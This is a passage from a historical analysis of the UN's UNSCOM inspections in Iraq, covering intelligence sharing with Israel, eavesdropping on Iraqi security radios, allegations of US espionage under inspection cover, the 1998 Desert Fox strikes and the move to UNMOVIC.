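In April 1991 Ekeus wrote to about 185 governments asking what they knew of Iraq's weapons. About 35 replied, including Israel, which sent three pages. Israel then gave its information to the United States, hoping Washington would pass it on, but American rules forbade releasing another country's intelligence to the UN unless American sources could confirm it. Ritter said the reports piled up in Washington. He urged Ekeus to go to the Israelis directly, but Ekeus thought this too sensitive.

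In 1994 the head of research in Israeli military intelligence flew to New York to offer UNSCOM help. Duelfer recalled that the experts first met in March at a small hotel near the UN. The Israelis knew something about how Iraq's security services were organized, which UNSCOM had not been collecting information on.

That October Ritter went to Israel with Smidovich and a German colleague. He said that Ekeus approved the trip reluctantly, warning, "If this gets out, we're dead." Ritter asked Israel's director of military intelligence for help that he would not describe to Sutterlin. In December the Israelis turned down part of the request, saying it would be dangerous for both sides and that they normally did such things only for themselves. They agreed to help plan searches for weapons that Iraq kept moving. Israeli officers knew how to pick out one car in a convoy because that was how they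 killed militia leaders in Lebanon.

To share more intelligence, the Israeli officers needed an excuse that would satisfy their own government, and the U-2 film provided one. UNSCOM would bring the film to Israel, where Israeli interpreters would look at it with the inspectors. When the interpreters saw something UNSCOM ought to know about, their superiors could release more intelligence about it. Ekeus and the Americans approved. The United States owned the plane and saw its film first, but Israel now saw it too, along with inspectors who could explain what was inside the buildings. The Israelis insisted on dealing only with Ritter, so the relationship depended entirely on him.

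Ritter considered Israel's help perhaps the most valuable that any government gave UNSCOM. He also said that by 1997 the inspectors had more or less exhausted what the United States could tell them. Duelfer likewise thought UNSCOM had overtaken American intelligence on Iraq by 1995, when it acquired the chicken-farm documents. It still needed technical and practical support from Washington, but that support was not always reliable. The first search aimed at the concealment mechanism was due in November 1995, but the Americans repeatedly promised help and did not provide it. Duelfer persuaded Ekeus to cancel, partly to make a point, and the search took place in March 1996.

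### Scanners

By then UNSCOM was also listening to Iraqi radio. American officials confirmed this in January 1999, and *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) gave the most detailed account. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for digital recorders and commercial scanners, which pick up a wide range of radio frequencies. In 1996 Ekeus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions". Inspectors carried the equipment into Iraq and recorded the radio traffic, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded and translated them.

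The signals were low-powered VHF, according to Gellman, so inspectors had to intercept them from inside Iraq. A former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, told Vest and Madsen (1999) for their Village Voice article, *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that a weak signal may not travel far enough for a satellite to catch it. Unlike the American government, UNSCOM had people in Baghdad.

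The inspectors mapped the frequencies used by the directorate that dealt with them, the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and the office of the president's secretary. They recorded warnings to weapons facilities that a team was coming, and orders to hide things. The analysts were abroad and their results arrived too late to help during an inspection, but UNSCOM learned from the recordings how the concealment worked.

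Press accounts differ on the inspectors' access to the intercepted traffic. Lynch reported that the United States had supplied the scanners, and that inspectors at their Baghdad headquarters could listen to radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Officials told the Post that inspectors never had the traffic in real time. Both accounts could be right if some conversations were in plain Arabic and the important ones were in code, but neither paper reported this.

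Saddam Hussein's guards also moved the evidence, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so the operation was almost certain to collect secrets about his safety. Ekeus said that he had told members of the Security Council about this early in 1997. Ritter told Lynch that if his team found anything about the president's personal safety, "we would dump it". But foreign analysts had decoded the recording before UNSCOM read the transcript, so the inspectors could throw away only their own copy.

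Ekeus defended the eavesdropping as a countermeasure. He told the oral historians that Iraq was recording everything the inspectors said and that the resolutions gave UNSCOM the right to use sensors. He had arranged for several nationalities to take part and for a country other than the United States to lead. He had an arguable legal case, since the 1991 letters set no limit on what UNSCOM's equipment could record. But Iraq had agreed to let inspectors install equipment for observation and monitoring without being told that this included intercepting the radios of the president's bodyguards.

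Ritter's interview is also least reliable on this subject. In October 1998 Sutterlin asked him about an Israeli newspaper interview in which he had spoken of breaking a code with Israel's help. Ritter said this was a figure of speech, like untying a knot, and that no cryptographic code was involved. Less than three months later, Lippman and Gellman reported that Israel's codebreaking service, Unit 8200, had been giving UNSCOM complete transcripts. Ritter had warned Sutterlin that he would not discuss sources and methods, so he may have felt he had no choice. Still, his denials in the interview are weaker evidence than his admissions.

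### The American takeover

In March 1998 the United States took control of the listening. It replaced the portable scanners with fixed automatic equipment, which officials called "black boxes". The boxes tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. They sent the traffic to a satellite station in a neighbouring country, which relayed it to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland.

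American officials said they made the change for the inspectors' safety, because Iraq might have harmed anyone it caught carrying a scanner. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get the intelligence for itself. "They bullied their way in and took it over," he told Lynch. He told Vest and Madsen that the British withdrew their people when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. A longtime British intelligence officer told the Village Voice that the reason was instead lingering resentment over an American interception of UN codes in Bosnia.

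The safety argument was fair and explains why UNSCOM stopped using portable scanners, but not why the new equipment had to send the traffic it intercepted only to Fort Meade, when Israel and Britain could presumably have continued decoding it.

Under the old system UNSCOM had chosen what to record and had received full transcripts from Israel. Now the NSA chose the frequencies and returned "tear line" versions that left out whatever it did not want to share. Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to read them. It excluded Ritter, who ran the concealment investigation, because, according to Lippman and Gellman, his wife was Russian and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. The newspaper did not say which information was under investigation. Ritter's liaison work in Israel had required approval from both Ekeus and Washington.

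Ritter complained that by the time he resigned in August 1998 the United States had not given the UN operation a single briefing. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, and had passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM had no way to check. Some of its officials suspected that the NSA was decoding slowly on purpose to hide how well the system worked, so the Americans arranged a visit to Fort Meade to let them see the raw material. The visit may have reassured them about particular transcripts, but they could not learn much from it about traffic that the boxes had been set to ignore.

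Ritter told Vest and Madsen of another complaint, from inside the operation. He said the Americans wanted a foreigner with an American security clearance to run the equipment, and that UNSCOM brought in an Australian in July 1998. Early in August the Australian told him privately that the volume of data was very high, that nobody told him whether it was any use, and that in his experience this was a massive intelligence operation that did not match what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. This account comes only from Ritter, who had fallen out with Washington by the time he gave it. But it agrees with American officials' most important admission, that they had kept some of the material for themselves, including information that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein. They added that it had turned out to be of little value.

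Butler denied the charge, telling Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed the Americans such a function inside his organisation. He said that UNSCOM could accept help from any member state and that he had never used it to help the United States. This is hard to reconcile with what American officials told the Post two days later, unless he meant that UNSCOM had formally stayed in charge of something that Washington ran.

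Press reports also disagreed about who did the work. In the versions Vest and Madsen collected, the New York Times described one CIA officer setting up one device, Time described several military intelligence agents planting bugs all over Baghdad, and the Wall Street Journal described an NSA device and a series of earlier operations. Vest and Madsen thought the most likely answer was the Special Collection Service, a secret joint unit of the CIA and the NSA, but they relied largely on unnamed intelligence officials. Ritter insisted that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover without his knowing. Intelligence veterans told the same reporters that he probably wouldn't have known.

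### The cameras

UNSCOM's cameras were part of its long-term monitoring, which the commission declared fully operational in late 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. Iraq had negotiated over the cameras in detail. Duelfer recalled that in 1994 UNSCOM wanted to place a camera with a telephoto lens some distance from a factory gate, because a cable could carry the picture only about 150 feet. The Iraqis objected that the camera would show the area outside the facility, which was against their principles. They offered to move the gate and the wall closer to the camera instead.

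The camera network began in May 1993 and grew to cover more than 300 sites, according to Gellman. At first the cameras recorded on tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The signal was too weak to cover the whole distance, so relay stations along the route amplified it.

Gellman, citing unnamed officials and documents, reported that American intelligence had built antennas into the structure of those relay stations. The antennas could intercept the microwave links that connected Iraqi army commanders to infantry and tanks in the field. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting these links because each sends a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next. The technicians placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi network.

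The United States had lent UNSCOM these technicians to install and maintain the cameras. The system's chief designer was a military intelligence engineer who made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed with its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two more technicians worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

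An American official with direct knowledge called this channel's intercepts "normal military communications", useful only as part of a larger picture. They had nothing to do with banned weapons, and an inspector pointed out that UNSCOM had no interest in when Iraq's V Corps rotated its troops.

Washington already had a share of the scanner traffic by then, but it wanted another source. An American official said that "we were very concerned about protecting our independence of access" to Iraqi military communications, and that Washington did not want to rely on a multinational body that might change how it operated. For the same reason, the United States did not tell Ekeus or Butler. Gellman's sources said that the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that he could keep UNSCOM staff from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Officials admitted that they had weighed the risk of discrediting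 international arms control, and had decided that discovery was unlikely and that the stakes in Iraq justified the risk.

Ekeus did not believe the story, telling Gellman, "I think it can't be true." The relay stations stood in the open, in Iraqi hands, and Iraqi counterintelligence was constantly taking them apart, so it would have noticed any part that had nothing to do with sending pictures to Baghdad.

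Ekeus had a point, because Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991 and would gladly have shown the world a hidden antenna. But the builders knew that Iraqis would examine the stations, and a relay station is a good place to hide an antenna because it needs antennas anyway. Ekeus was also judging by what was likely, since the Americans, if the report was right, had made sure he would have no direct knowledge. A year later he was less sure. He told the oral historians that he did not know whether it was true, that it had happened more under his successor if it had happened at all, and that it would have been "stupid beyond belief". By Gellman's dates, the installation took place while Ekeus was still in charge.

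Gellman's sources also gave details that support the main claim, though these are not independent of it. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever a U-2 passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions, and told Tehran that the Americans might be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

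The government's own behaviour is better evidence. In January a senior official said flatly that the United States did not put people on UN teams as its agents. In late February the State Department's deputy spokesman was still dismissing such charges as propaganda for Saddam Hussein. But when Gellman put the new allegations to the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, none of them would repeat a categorical denial. The government also asked the Post not to print the names of the three technicians. This request suggests that they were intelligence officers, though it doesn't prove what they had built.

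### Admitted, reported and denied

| Claim | Officially admitted? | Reported by | Denied or doubted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded the radios of Iraqi security services in 1996–97 | Yes, by American officials in January 1999; Ekeus later defended it | Lynch; Lippman and Gellman | Nobody |
| The United States kept some intercepts for its own use | Yes, by American officials, who called it a windfall of little value | Lippman and Gellman | Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States |
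| The United States ran the listening alone from spring 1998 | Yes, by American officials | Ritter, by name | Butler denied handing it over |
| It pushed Britain and Israel out to gain control | No | Ritter, by name | American officials, who cited inspectors' safety |
| It hid antennas in the camera relay stations | No; the State Department would neither confirm nor deny | Gellman, from unnamed officials and documents | Ekeus thought it impossible, then said he did not know |
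| The CIA told Duelfer but not Ekeus or Butler | No | Gellman, from unnamed sources | Nobody; Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing of the matter |

American officials defended what they had admitted by calling it a by-product of inspections. An inspector looking for weapons will learn other things too, as Ritter did when he read the Special Republican Guard's logbooks. An inspection becomes cover when an intelligence service uses the inspectors' access to collect something it wants for itself. If Gellman's sources were right, the antennas in the relay stations were a case of cover, since UNSCOM didn't know about them and had no use for the traffic. The intelligence from the 1996 scanners was a by-product, because UNSCOM chose what to record and wanted it for its own searches.

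The black boxes of 1998 intercepted networks that UNSCOM had good reason to monitor, but the NSA picked the frequencies and decided what to pass on. The same recording could therefore serve both UNSCOM's inspections and American intelligence. Whether the American collection was a by-product of the inspections or used them as cover depends on what the Americans intended, which neither UNSCOM nor Iraq could see.

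The excuse that intelligence was a by-product of the inspections is also weaker if everyone expected it. Ekeus had told Council members in 1997 that tracking weapons might mean tracking the president, so any government that lent equipment after that knew what else it might get. Duelfer mentioned that people wondered why the United States was so generous to UNSCOM, when a favourable report from the inspectors would have brought the end of the oil embargo closer. He did not suggest that intelligence was the reason, and Washington had a plain interest in finding the weapons, but it could have wanted both the weapons found and the intelligence.

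It hardly mattered to Iraq whether the NSA had sought a transcript from the office of the president's secretary or had come across it while searching for missiles, because it would be equally useful to someone planning a coup. UNSCOM could have limited the danger without having to judge anyone's motives if it had owned the recorders, employed the codebreakers and read everything first. But it had no codebreakers, so in 1996 Ekeus could either send the recordings abroad or keep them at UNSCOM, where nobody could read them.

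## August 1998 to 1999: resignation, bombing, disclosure and the end of UNSCOM

On 3 August 1998, four months after inspectors toured the empty palaces, Iraq broke off talks with Butler in Baghdad. He had hoped to bring the missile and chemical files close to completion and then take up concealment. On 5 August Iraq suspended disarmament inspections and limited UNSCOM's monitoring to sites it had declared. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by UNSCOM Executive Chairman* (1998), Butler told reporters on 27 August that this reduced monitoring had found no evidence of banned activity, though he wanted to see other sites too.

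The Security Council had threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it broke the promise that Annan brought back in February. Iraq had now broken it, but this time the Clinton administration backed away from threatening force. Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* reports that Washington wanted to shift responsibility to the Council, particularly to France, Russia and China, which had argued Iraq's case. On 9 September the Council condemned Iraq in Resolution 1194 and suspended its regular reviews of sanctions, but offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's disarmament if Iraq resumed cooperation.

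### Ritter's charge

Ritter resigned on 26 August. In his letter he wrote that "the illusion of arms control is more dangerous than no arms control at all," and accused the Council of refusing to enforce its own resolutions and Annan of letting Iraq use his office to air its grievances.

Ritter also charged that the United States had undercut the inspections. The next day the Washington Post, citing American and diplomatic sources, reported that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright or other senior officials had contacted Butler at least six times since November 1997 to head off planned searches. According to the Post's sources, Albright suggested in March 1998 that Ritter be removed from coming inspections. Butler refused, and the United States and Britain then withdrew some of the intelligence support for surprise searches. This dispute may also help explain why the United States took over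 the eavesdropping that month. Officials said the reason was the inspectors' safety, while Ritter said the United States wanted control.

Albright admitted discussing "timing and tactics" but denied telling Butler how to do his job. Butler called the claim of undue pressure "utterly false". He said American representatives, like those of other governments, had often told him their concerns, but he made the operational decisions. According to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, a group that follows the UN, American officials acknowledged that Washington and London had privately urged him to stop trying to carry out surprise inspections in Baghdad because they wanted to avoid a confrontation.

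Nobody seriously disputed that the conversations took place. Butler's distinction between hearing opinions and taking orders was weak, since the government offering the opinions also flew UNSCOM's U-2 and controlled the intercepts. But if the Post's sources were right about March, he was able to refuse.

Ritter was a more reliable witness to his own dealings than to Iraq's weapons. After resigning, he said that Iraq had three nuclear devices complete except for their cores and could rebuild its other weapons programmes within six months. But in June 2000 he wrote that UNSCOM could have determined as early as 1997 that Iraq was qualitatively disarmed, according to excerpts in SourceWatch's *Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. Butler said in an interview, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), that Ritter had also described conversations that never happened, including a meeting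 between Butler and Albright in Bahrain.

Iraq wrote to the Council on 30 August that the resignation confirmed American control of UNSCOM, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998). Ritter complained that Washington was holding the inspectors back, which is not how Iraq had usually described American control. But both Ritter and Iraq assumed that Washington influenced which buildings the inspectors entered.

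### Four weeks of inspections

On 31 October Iraq ended all of UNSCOM's work in the country, including monitoring. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November. With American and British air strikes close, Iraq reversed its decision in a letter on 14 November. Its ambassador revised the letter twice to meet American objections and the Council's questions, according to The Irish Times' *Iraqi letter revised twice*. The inspectors returned on 17 November. The Council would begin its comprehensive review only if Annan confirmed, from reports by UNSCOM and the IAEA, that Iraq was cooperating fully.

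*Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) forwarded Butler's report to the Council. Much of the month had gone well. Iraq cooperated with most monitoring inspections and let teams into undeclared sites without notice, except one that an Iranian opposition group occupied and that Iraq said it did not control.

UNSCOM asked Iraq for 12 sets of documents and received 64 pages about one missile unit, which did not seem to contain what it wanted. Iraq also refused to return a document that inspectors had found at the air force's headquarters in July. It recorded how many special munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s and would have helped UNSCOM count Iraq's chemical weapons. In smaller disputes, Iraqi officials put conditions on photographing bombs, and on 11 December they kept a team out of a monitored building because it was a Friday.

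Inspectors also searched six locations for banned material or activity. Iraq let them into the first two, a military facility and a Special Security Organization cable office, without conditions. The third was a Baath Party headquarters. Butler said UNSCOM had chosen it on "solid evidence", but he did not say who had supplied the evidence. Iraq declared the building sensitive and invoked Ekeus's 1996 rules, which allowed in only a small group. Butler believed that he and Aziz had replaced those limits in December 1997, and he had told the chief inspector to do whatever a credible search required. The Iraqis asked for a formal letter saying what the team was looking for, and after long discussions the inspectors still did not have satisfactory access.

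Iraq could make a case for the old rules, because Butler had never formally renegotiated them and the February memorandum had kept UNSCOM's "existing procedures" without listing them. The demand for a letter was harder to defend, because telling Iraq what inspectors wanted would also tell it what to remove.

At a fourth site, the former headquarters of the Special Security Organization, the inspectors found that Iraq had already removed anything relevant. The fifth was a private house. At the sixth, the offices of Iraq's military industry corporation, they concluded that the Iraqis had been expecting them. Butler cancelled the rest of the programme, and no one tried to enter a presidential site.

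He told the Council that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, reported on the same month that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation". The two bodies were asking for different things, as the IAEA had only a few questions left and was not trying to enter party offices. Annan told the Council that UNSCOM's report presented "a mixed picture" and offered it three options, none of which involved force: decide that it was too early for the review, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review anyway.

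Critics thought Butler had written his conclusion for Washington. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, cites a Washington Post article in which a diplomat "generally sympathetic to Washington" said Butler could equally have reported difficulties in five of about 300 inspections. Dixon, writing in the Australian left-wing paper Green Left, quotes two other American newspaper reports from that week. The Post reported that Clinton administration officials had helped shape Butler's text over several conversations, and The New York Times reported that he had briefed American officials on his conclusions as early as 11 December, four days before he submitted his report.

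The facts in the report fit either summary. Iraq had promised full cooperation, so a handful of refusals was enough to break the promise, and Iraq refused at the sites where UNSCOM most expected to find documents. But if the newspapers were right, a government preparing to bomb Iraq saw and influenced the finding before the rest of the Council had read it, which would have compromised the report even if it was entirely accurate.

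### The inspectors leave

On the night of Tuesday 15 December, Butler ordered his inspectors out of Baghdad because he expected an attack, the Post reported that week. American and British forces struck the next evening, while the Council was meeting. Butler told Scoblic that he had not known what the decision would be and remembered thinking, "Oh my God, they've really done it." He could have expected an attack without knowing that one had been decided. The operation, which the United States called Desert Fox, ended on 19 December.

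The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 to avoid being bombed, but American newspapers often said afterwards that Iraq had expelled them. FAIR counted at least five instances in the Post by February 2000 and seven in the New York Times before it printed a correction. The newspapers probably confused several events, because Iraq had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997, stopped UNSCOM's work in October 1998, and refused to readmit anyone after the strikes. The error made the bombing appear to be a response to an expulsion.

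### January: the story comes out

The Post had published an outline of UNSCOM's eavesdropping in October 1998 but withheld the operational details at the government's request. On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Boston Globe published much more. Gellman (1999) quoted confidants of Annan, who said that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States penetrate the security service around Saddam Hussein. Gellman also quoted a September 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had seen none of the data from the three eavesdropping missions it had run since January. Ekeus made this complaint 18 months before the United States took over the listening.

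Annan's spokesman replied the same day that Annan had "only rumours" and no evidence of any kind, and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations when Annan asked him about them, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). He also said that Annan was not pressing Butler to resign. A day later the spokesman, Fred Eckhard, conceded that the latest newspaper reports tended to lend the allegations more credence, according to the United Nations' summary of his briefing, *Daily Press Briefing* (1999). He added that Annan would like to know who had felt free to talk to a newspaper about his views, but was "not into witch hunts".

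Someone close to Annan had clearly leaked the story. One adviser told Gellman that Annan would rather see the press report it than confront Washington. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quoted State Department spokesman James Rubin blaming the leak on people on the 38th floor of the UN building, where Annan had his office. They also cited sources who said Annan's team wanted Butler gone because they believed the UN could never lift sanctions on Iraq while he ran UNSCOM. Whatever the motive for the leak, American officials confirmed its main point within two days.

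On 7 January the Post ran an editorial, "Back-Stabbing at the U.N.", that called the leak a "gutless ploy" and said Annan and his aides should have raised their concerns in private. The Post had reported the day before that they had done so. Annan had questioned Butler at his home, and two senior aides had asked Butler and an American assistant secretary of state, both of whom said they knew nothing of eavesdropping under cover of inspections. FAIR later quoted the editorial as a sign of newspapers' discomfort with the story.

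American officials changed their account several times over the next two months:

- On 5 January a White House spokesman would say only that the United States had met its obligation to help UNSCOM.
- On 6 January Rubin said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". This left open the possibility that it had collected such information for another purpose.
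- On 7 January the New York Times ran the headline "U.S. Spied on Iraq Under U.N. Cover, Officials Now Say", as Solomon, in *War and Forgetfulness*, recalls. The same day a senior official told invited reporters that Americans on the teams had not been agents.
- On 8 January the Post reported that officials had confirmed the radio intercepts and admitted keeping some material for American use. Until the previous day, Lippman and Gellman noted, officials had denied using it for American purposes.
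- On 23 February the State Department was dismissing espionage charges as propaganda.
- On 2 March, when the Post reported the hidden antennas, officials would not repeat a categorical denial.

Officials moved towards admission in January but returned to denial in February, when Ritter made new charges. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) reports that Ritter wrote in a forthcoming book that the CIA had placed its people on inspection teams from 1992 and that he had planned some of the largest searches with a senior CIA official. He also wrote that an inspection had coincided with a failed coup in June 1996. He had no proof of a connection, and Inter Press Service quoted him calling it "a strong set of coincidences".

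The White House's reply on 2 March was as narrow as Rubin's in January. Its spokesman, David Leavy, told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to change the Iraqi regime. But the Post's new report was about intelligence unrelated to supporting UNSCOM. Rubin told Gellman (1999) that Iraq was a unique case and need not be a precedent for other arms-control agreements, because countries joined those voluntarily.

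Ekeus and Butler had defended UNSCOM in January. Ekeus said that UN inspectors had run the eavesdropping, and told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, that he had realised it might look like spying on Saddam Hussein. Butler told a news conference, "We have never conducted spying for anybody." Charles Duelfer defended UNSCOM's use of experts with intelligence backgrounds by saying that "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts".

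In Gellman's March report, close associates quoted Butler as saying privately that if the new allegations were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". By July he was telling Scoblic that the evidence for an extra circuit was credible but that he could not know what had happened behind his back. He also said that Russia was shedding "crocodile tears" and that his staff from countries other than the United States had been leaking reports to their governments. He did not name the countries, and nobody accused those governments of hiding antennas in UNSCOM's equipment.

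Iraqi officials claimed vindication and called the reports "nothing new", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Iraq had already refused to take UNSCOM back without a new leader and structure, and that week it ruled out inspections of any kind.

### The target list

Lynch wrote on 6 January that it was "unclear" whether the intercepts had helped to choose the December targets. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* later went further than Lynch had, stating that, according to the newspaper reports, the information had helped Washington to target the regime.

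The best evidence came on 17 January, when the Post published Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*. William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, had the list of 100 targets and had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He gave this breakdown:

| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces and ministries | 20 | 18 |
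| "Weapons of mass destruction security" | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |

Arkin wrote that pilots and missile crews used folders based on those UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings. The forces hit the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions, the Special Security Organization's computer centre and the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, whom Ritter had called the head of concealment. Installations connected with Saddam Hussein's protection made up a fifth of the 1998 target list, whereas in 1991 the forces had struck only two.

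UNSCOM's monitoring was also useful for the weapons targets. Its cameras covered all the suspected missile plants on the list, and it had catalogued equipment that Iraq could not easily replace. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, would bomb only sites identified with a high degree of certainty, and Arkin wrote that the planners could not pinpoint chemical or biological weapons sites well enough to meet that test. So after seven years of inspections, American planners knew more about Saddam Hussein's guards than about where any remaining weapons were, and the weapons section of the list was short.

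Arkin did not name the people who told him about the folders, and the United States had other sources on Iraq's security services, including defectors. But American officials partly confirmed his account, conceding in Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) that the 1998 listening devices had recorded information that could provide details of possible bombing targets. A senior intelligence official said it had "helped us only moderately".

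Washington hardly needed the secret devices for this. It saw the U-2 film before UNSCOM did and debriefed American inspectors, and UNSCOM's leaders knew it. If UNSCOM's information helped in choosing the bombing targets, most of it could have come through arrangements that Ekeus and Butler had accepted. Nothing in those arrangements prevented a government from using what it learned to attack the country under inspection.

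The label "weapons of mass destruction security" rested on the same reasoning as the defence of the eavesdropping. Because the president's guards also hid weapons evidence, the United States could treat both listening to their radios and bombing their barracks as disarmament. Iraqi officials had worried in the spring about inspectors recording exact coordinates at the palaces, and their concern proved reasonable. The target list included the Republican Palace and Radwaniyah, which the inspectors had surveyed, though no source shows that the planners used that survey.

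### What ended UNSCOM

Iraq ended the disarmament searches in August 1998 and all other work in October, the inspectors left for good in December, and the main disclosures came in January 1999. Vest and Madsen wrote that February that revelations of American manipulation "ultimately killed UNSCOM", but the dates don't support this as an explanation of why inspections stopped.

The spying could have influenced Iraq even before it was publicly reported. American officials thought the Iraqis might have suspected someone was listening, because they used code words on their encrypted radios. A government that believed inspectors were tracking its president would want them out. However, Iraq's stated demand in August was an end to the oil embargo. Spying may have hardened Iraq's attitude, but it doesn't explain why the ban also covered inspections by the IAEA, which none of the eavesdropping reports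 implicated.

Obstruction explains more, but Iraq had been obstructing UNSCOM since 1991 and the inspections had continued. By 1998 the Security Council was less willing to respond. Butler told Scoblic that UNSCOM had lost the Council's political support. According to Crossette, Russia and France began pressing in the autumn of 1997 to replace active disarmament with long-term monitoring and to lift sanctions. Butler blamed anxiety about American power and their economic interests, and Weiner (1999) noted in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that Iraq owed France and Russia billions of dollars. They also had a serious argument, because the embargo gave Iraq nothing for partial disarmament and hurt ordinary Iraqis. The United States had weakened its own position by asking Butler to avoid searches that might force it to act.

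Ritter told Weiner that with the bombing "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". The strikes did end the inspectors' presence and gave Iraq a reason not to let them back in. But without the strikes, UNSCOM would have stayed in Iraq under restrictions that, Butler had just told the Council, made disarmament impossible.

Before the January articles appeared, but when officials already knew that reporters were working on the story, a senior American policymaker told Gellman that Iraq needed "some kind of an entity" to check compliance, and no longer insisted that it be UNSCOM. In mid-January France proposed ending the oil embargo in return for a new monitoring system, and the U.S. State Department found positive elements in the plan, according to its *Daily Press Briefing* (1999). Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

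Without the spying, the Council would still have been split over sanctions and Iraq would probably still have kept inspectors out in 1999, but UNSCOM's supporters could have argued for sending the same organisation back. That was very hard after March. Even a UN panel that wanted more intrusive monitoring advised using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

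## 1999 to 2003: the successor body and its rules on intelligence

In January 1999 the Security Council created a panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, to find a way of getting inspectors back into Iraq. The panel met twice in early 1999, and the Washington Post reported the hidden antennas between the two sessions. It advised the UN to hire inspectors instead of borrowing them. Springer noted that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. One was Charles Duelfer, whom the CIA had told about the antennas, according to Gellman's sources.

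### What the Amorim panel proposed

Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported that the inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. The panel thought that further investigation by the same methods might have reached a "point of impasse". UNSCOM had kept its searches for old weapons separate from its monitoring of industry because it expected Iraq to make a full disclosure before monitoring began. The panel proposed merging the two, so that inspectors would keep investigating the old weapons while they monitored factories and military sites. The inspectors needed no new rights for this, because the Council's resolutions already allowed everything the panel proposed.

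Several of its recommendations matched weak points in UNSCOM's arrangements:

- The UN should employ inspectors directly where it could and limit the use of experts whose governments paid them. Staff would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from any government.
- The UN should write specifications for all monitoring equipment, "including power units", buy new technology independently and have qualified people maintain it.
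- It should be able to draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.
- Its relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", and nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions.

The first recommendation got the most attention, but the second would have done more to prevent what Gellman described. The borrowed American technicians could hide antennas because they installed and serviced the equipment, and giving the inspectors UN contracts would not have changed that.

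The panel's advice on handling information was mostly about protecting inspection plans and the sources behind governments' tips. The panel reasoned that governments would share more if they trusted the inspectors to keep secrets.

### Resolution 1284

The Council took nearly nine months to act on the report. On 17 December 1999 it passed Resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inherited all of UNSCOM's rights, including those in the May 1991 letters. The Council specified that UNMOVIC's staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter.

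The resolution also added an intermediate stage that the 1991 terms had lacked. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days and made progress on the main outstanding questions, the Council would suspend the economic sanctions, even if Iraq had not yet met all the conditions for ending them. But the Council had not settled what financial controls would remain during a suspension, so Iraq could not tell how much the offer was worth. Iraq rejected the resolution, and no inspector entered the country under it for almost three years.

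Hans Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became UNMOVIC's executive chairman in January 2000.

### One official, one direction

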